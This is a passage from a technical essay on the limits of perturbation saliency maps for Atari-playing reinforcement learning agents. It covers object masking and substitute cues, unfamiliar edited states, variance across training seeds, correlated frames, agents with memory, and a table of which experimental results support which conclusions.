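If the ball's height b and the opponent's height e are both 10, and masking an object sets its height to 0, the result depends on how the agent combines them. With an output of 0.2b + 0.8e, masking the ball lowers the output from 10 to 8, and masking the opponent lowers it to 2. Both objects are salient, but only masking the opponent changes the action. With an output of max(b, e), the larger of the two heights, masking either object changes nothing because the other height is still 10. Masking both lowers the output to 0. A map that masks one object at a time would show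 neither as salient, even though the agent has no other information.

| Output | Ball masked | Opponent masked | Both masked | Joint effect minus the sum of the single effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 − (10 + 0) = 0 |
| 0.2b + 0.8e | 8 | 2 | 0 | 10 − (2 + 8) = 0 |
| max(b, e) | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 − (0 + 0) = 10 |
| min(b, e) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 − (10 + 10) = −10 |

Whenever b and e are equal, all four formulas give the same output, so they can be distinguished by the removals but not by ordinary play. In this model, a zero in the last column means that the effects of the two objects add up. A positive number means that each object can stand in for the other. A negative number means that the agent needs both, so removing one has the same effect as removing both.

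If removing an object on its own changes the agent's response, the response depends on that object. If the response stays the same, the object may still matter, because something else could carry the same information. Before calling the object irrelevant, one has to test removing it together with anything that could do so.

The rule applies to actions as well as outputs. Suppose the output is 0.5b + 0.5e and the agent moves up whenever it is above 4. Removing either object leaves an output of 5, so the agent still moves up. Removing both leaves 0, so it doesn't. The effects on the output add up exactly, but either object can substitute for the other in determining the action.

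Real games have such substitutes. In Amidar, the filled-in passages show the player's progress just as the score does, so an agent that lost one cue could still use the other. In Pong, hiding only the opponent's paddle ruined the agents' play, so neither b nor max(b, e) describes what they had learned.

The number of combinations to test grows quickly with the number of objects. Amidar's player, five enemies and score display make seven objects, which can be removed in 127 different combinations. Testing only pairs reduces this to 21, and testing only pairs of objects whose positions or values predict each other in ordinary play can reduce it further.

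Another weakness of masking is that a real network may not treat a missing object as one at height 0. Moving the object within its usual range avoids this problem, but then the direction of the move matters. Under max(b, e), lowering the ball from 10 to 2 changes nothing while the opponent stays at 10. If both start at 2, raising either to 10 makes the agent move up.

The same formula shows how saliency can jump between objects when the agent hasn't changed. The derivative of max(b, e) is 1 for the larger number and 0 for the smaller. With the ball at 10.1 and the opponent at 10, a Jacobian map highlights only the ball. If the two values are swapped, it highlights only the opponent, although the output is still 10.1.

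Even when removing an object has a clear effect, it shows only that the agent depends on that object. Maier and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which Jonas and Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a close relative of the Atari console's processor. These methods included lesioning, or disabling parts to see what stops working. The results looked meaningful but did not reveal how the chip is organised, even though its workings are completely known and the data were perfect.

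### Edits that lead to unfamiliar states

An edited state may also be so unfamiliar to the agent that its response reveals little about the object. Witty and colleagues grade this unfamiliarity by sorting states into three categories. On-policy states are those the agent reaches when it plays from the usual start. Off-policy states are those another player could reach but this agent doesn't. Unreachable states are valid game positions that no player could reach from the start.

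In their scheme, an agent performs well in a state s if

|v̂(s) − v(s)| < δ and v*(s) − v(s) < β

Here v̂ is the agent's forecast of its return from a state, v is the return it actually gets from that state, and v* is the return the best possible player would get. Because the margins δ and β are small, an agent needs both an accurate forecast and nearly optimal play. For off-policy and unreachable states, the same conditions apply to the Q-value of every action. Witty's group calls success in on-policy states "repetition", in off-policy states "interpolation", and in unreachable states "extrapolation", and points out that much of the field tests only repetition.

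The researchers produced off-policy states in Amidar by having the agent take over games that people or other agents had begun, or by making it take 10 or 20 random actions mid-game. For unreachable states, they edited the board before play. They removed or shifted enemies, filled in segments of passage, added a segment, or started the player in a random place some distance from the enemies.

The DQN agent did worst with filled-in segments and random starting places. But these games were still playable, since an agent trained with filled-in segments earned 77% of the original agent's normal reward, and one trained with random starting places earned 90%.

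The agent also made errors in forecasting reward. In normal games its forecasts were slightly off and too high about as often as too low, but in off-policy and unreachable states it always expected more reward than it got. In those states, a saliency map of Q-values or of a critic's value estimate may show which regions influence a mistaken forecast.

One can grade the edits in a saliency test the same way. Mirroring a Breakout wall so that the tunnel is on the right probably creates an off-policy state for an agent that tunnels on the left, but a person could reach that state by playing. Deleting bricks while leaving the displayed score at zero creates a screen that never occurs in a real game.

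It is better to reach the test state through play where possible. For example, a person or an agent trained on mirrored screens could dig a tunnel on the right and then hand the game over to the agent being tested. When play can't produce the state, the test needs a control edit that is equally unfamiliar to the agent but irrelevant to the hypothesis. Delfosse and colleagues list two edited versions of Amidar that turn the player into a paint roller and the enemies into pigs. If changing how an enemy looks harms the agent's play as much as moving it does, the harm from moving it is poor evidence that the agent tracks its distance.

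Witty and colleagues also compared the activity in the network's last layer between test states and training states. The agent tended to do worse the further a test state's activity was from that of the training states. Researchers could treat a large distance as a warning before interpreting an edit, but a small distance doesn't guarantee that the state is familiar to the agent. Witty and colleagues note that a network could also play badly because it treats two importantly different states as the same.

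### One agent per game

How an agent responds to an edit also depends on chance during its training. Atrey and colleagues tested one agent per game, and a second agent trained the same way might respond differently.

In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) measured how much agents' scores vary. For each combination of five Atari games and three training methods, they trained ten agents from different random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices made in training. Each agent then played 100 games. One set of Breakout agents averaged 209.3 points with a standard error of only 3.2, but the individual scores covered nearly the whole range possible on the first wall. If the average pools all 1,000 games, the standard deviation is about 100 points.

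In Q*bert, the scores of individual A2C agents formed two clusters. The mean of 2,425 lay between them, and hardly any games ended with a score near it. In Space Invaders, Clary and colleagues found two clusters only when they pooled the agents' scores, which suggests that the agents differed from one another. They recommend reporting the whole distribution of scores for several seeds.

More games from the same agent make the estimate for that agent more precise, but testing more agents is the only way to find out whether a result is typical. Tosch and colleagues trained ten agents on Breakout with ACKTR, a relative of A2C, and one of them averaged below 2 points. A study of that agent alone would have revealed very little about the method.

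Tosch's group describes its tests as useful for checking a single agent before deployment, or for proving that a behaviour can occur. One agent can also refute a claim about all agents trained the same way, but it can't establish what most of them do. If the only agent tested shows a pattern, the one-sided 95% lower confidence limit on the share of such agents that show it is 5%. If ten out of ten show it, the limit is 74%.

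Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* that training runs with similar returns can still produce agents that behave differently. They measure this by comparing the action probabilities of pairs of agents in situations such agents typically visit. In 18 simulated control tasks, none of them Atari games, their training method reduced the differences by up to a factor of about 100 while keeping performance competitive.

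That measure could help researchers pick a varied set of agents for a saliency test, but it doesn't cover edited games. An agent that follows the ball in Pong and one that copies the opponent's paddle can agree almost perfectly until an edit separates the two cues, so the comparison has to include the edited states.

### Frames that are not independent

The p-values for Amidar are too low because neighbouring frames are not independent. For a correlation between two series that change slowly from frame to frame, a standard approximation to the effective sample size is

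n′ = n (1 − ρ₁ρ₂) / (1 + ρ₁ρ₂)

where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the correlations of each series with itself one frame earlier. If both are 0.95, then 1,000 frames are worth about 51 independent ones. A correlation of −0.2, similar to some of those between distance and perturbation saliency in Amidar, would then have a p-value of about 0.16 instead of far below 0.001.

A simple remedy is to calculate one number per game, such as the average change in saliency after the edit, and treat the games as the data points. The games need varied starts, because otherwise an agent can play a deterministic game nearly the same way each time. For a claim about a training method, the agents are the data points, so ten agents playing 50 games each provide ten observations rather than 500.

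### Agents with memory

An agent with memory bases its action on the current observation and on what it has stored from earlier ones:

hₜ = g(hₜ₋₁, oₜ)

An edit at step t changes the observation o but not the earlier memory h. If the agent acts as before, it may be ignoring the edited object, or it may be relying on its memory of where the object used to be.

Swapping memories can separate the two explanations. An experimenter can run the same stretch of Pong twice, once with the ball high and once with it low, and save the agent's memory and the next observation from each run. The experimenter then gives the network all four combinations of memory and observation. The agent is using the screen if its action depends on which observation it receives, and using what it stored earlier if its action depends on which memory it has. Because the mixed combinations are unfamiliar to the network,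 the test is worth repeating with an edit made early enough for the memory to reflect it.

### What saliency maps are good for

Despite these problems, a perturbation saliency map is still correct for the frame, blur and output used to compute it, and that is enough for many uses. Greydanus and colleagues write that most of their paper is about how an agent's current state affects its current policy. They used maps to look for agents that score well for the "wrong reasons" and to trace the bad decisions of agents that play poorly. But they went beyond local sensitivity when they inferred strategies, such as the "tunneling mode" in Breakout.

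Maps are also useful for deciding what to edit. In Amidar they highlighted the score display and in Pong the opponent's paddle, and edits confirmed that both affected play. Atrey and colleagues recommend this exploratory use. A wrongly highlighted object leads to one unnecessary experiment, but researchers may never test an object that the map misses. They should therefore also test objects that matter under the rules of the game but that the map doesn't highlight.

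A search found no paper devoted to rebutting Atrey's group. Huber and colleagues come closest, objecting that both the hypotheses and their verification rely on inspecting saliency maps by hand. Their objection is fair for the Breakout study, but less so for the Amidar studies, which measured saliency in fixed boxes and calculated correlations. Huber's group scores maps automatically instead. This avoids subjective judgement, but it tests only whether the highlighted pixels affect the output, so it can't replace a test of how the agent plays.

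In a related dispute about image classifiers, Adebayo and colleagues argued in 2018 that some popular saliency methods are unsuitable for explanation because their maps hardly depend on what the network has learned. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, challenge that critique by restating its aim in causal terms. They also note that there is no ground truth for what a correct map should look like. The dispute matters for Atari agents because Huber's tests with random weights follow the method of Adebayo and colleagues.

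Maier and colleagues agree with Atrey. They write that the edits showed popular explanations to be "frequently unfalsifiable" and that these explanations "do not hold up". Three case studies with one agent per game don't support claims that strong. They also write that a map can be wrong "with no way to tell", which is too pessimistic, because an edit can refute an explanation even if nobody knows how the network works inside. Confirming an explanation is harder, because several rules can fit the agent's responses to the same edits.

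### Which results permit which conclusions

In the table below, a researcher makes a saliency map of the policy's output on an unedited frame, then removes or changes one object in the game state. The researcher gets the next action by running the network on the edited observation, and measures long-run play with rollouts. The conclusions apply only to the agent and edit tested, and only if the test had enough trials and controlled for the edited state being unfamiliar to the agent.

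Long-run play can also change because the edit changed the game itself. If an experimenter opens a gap in the Breakout wall, the ball may fly through it whatever the agent does. To check for this, the experimenter can keep the gap in the game but paint bricks over it in the agent's observations. Any change that remains is due to the game rather than to the agent's response to the gap.

| Object salient | Next action changes | Long-run play changes | Permitted conclusion |
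|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The agent's play depends on the object, but how it uses the object is still open |
| Yes | Yes | No | The object affects individual moves without much effect on the measured outcome |
| Yes | No | Yes | The object matters at a later moment, or the edit changed the game itself |
| Yes | No | No | The object affects the output, but there is no evidence that it affects play; another object may be standing in for it |
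| No | Yes | Yes | The agent's play depends on the object, and the map missed it |
| No | Yes | No | The map missed an effect on individual moves that has little effect on the measured outcome |
| No | No | Yes | The object matters at a later moment that this map doesn't cover, or the edit changed the game itself |
| No | No | No | There is no evidence that the agent uses the object; to call it irrelevant, one must also remove it together with its possible substitutes |
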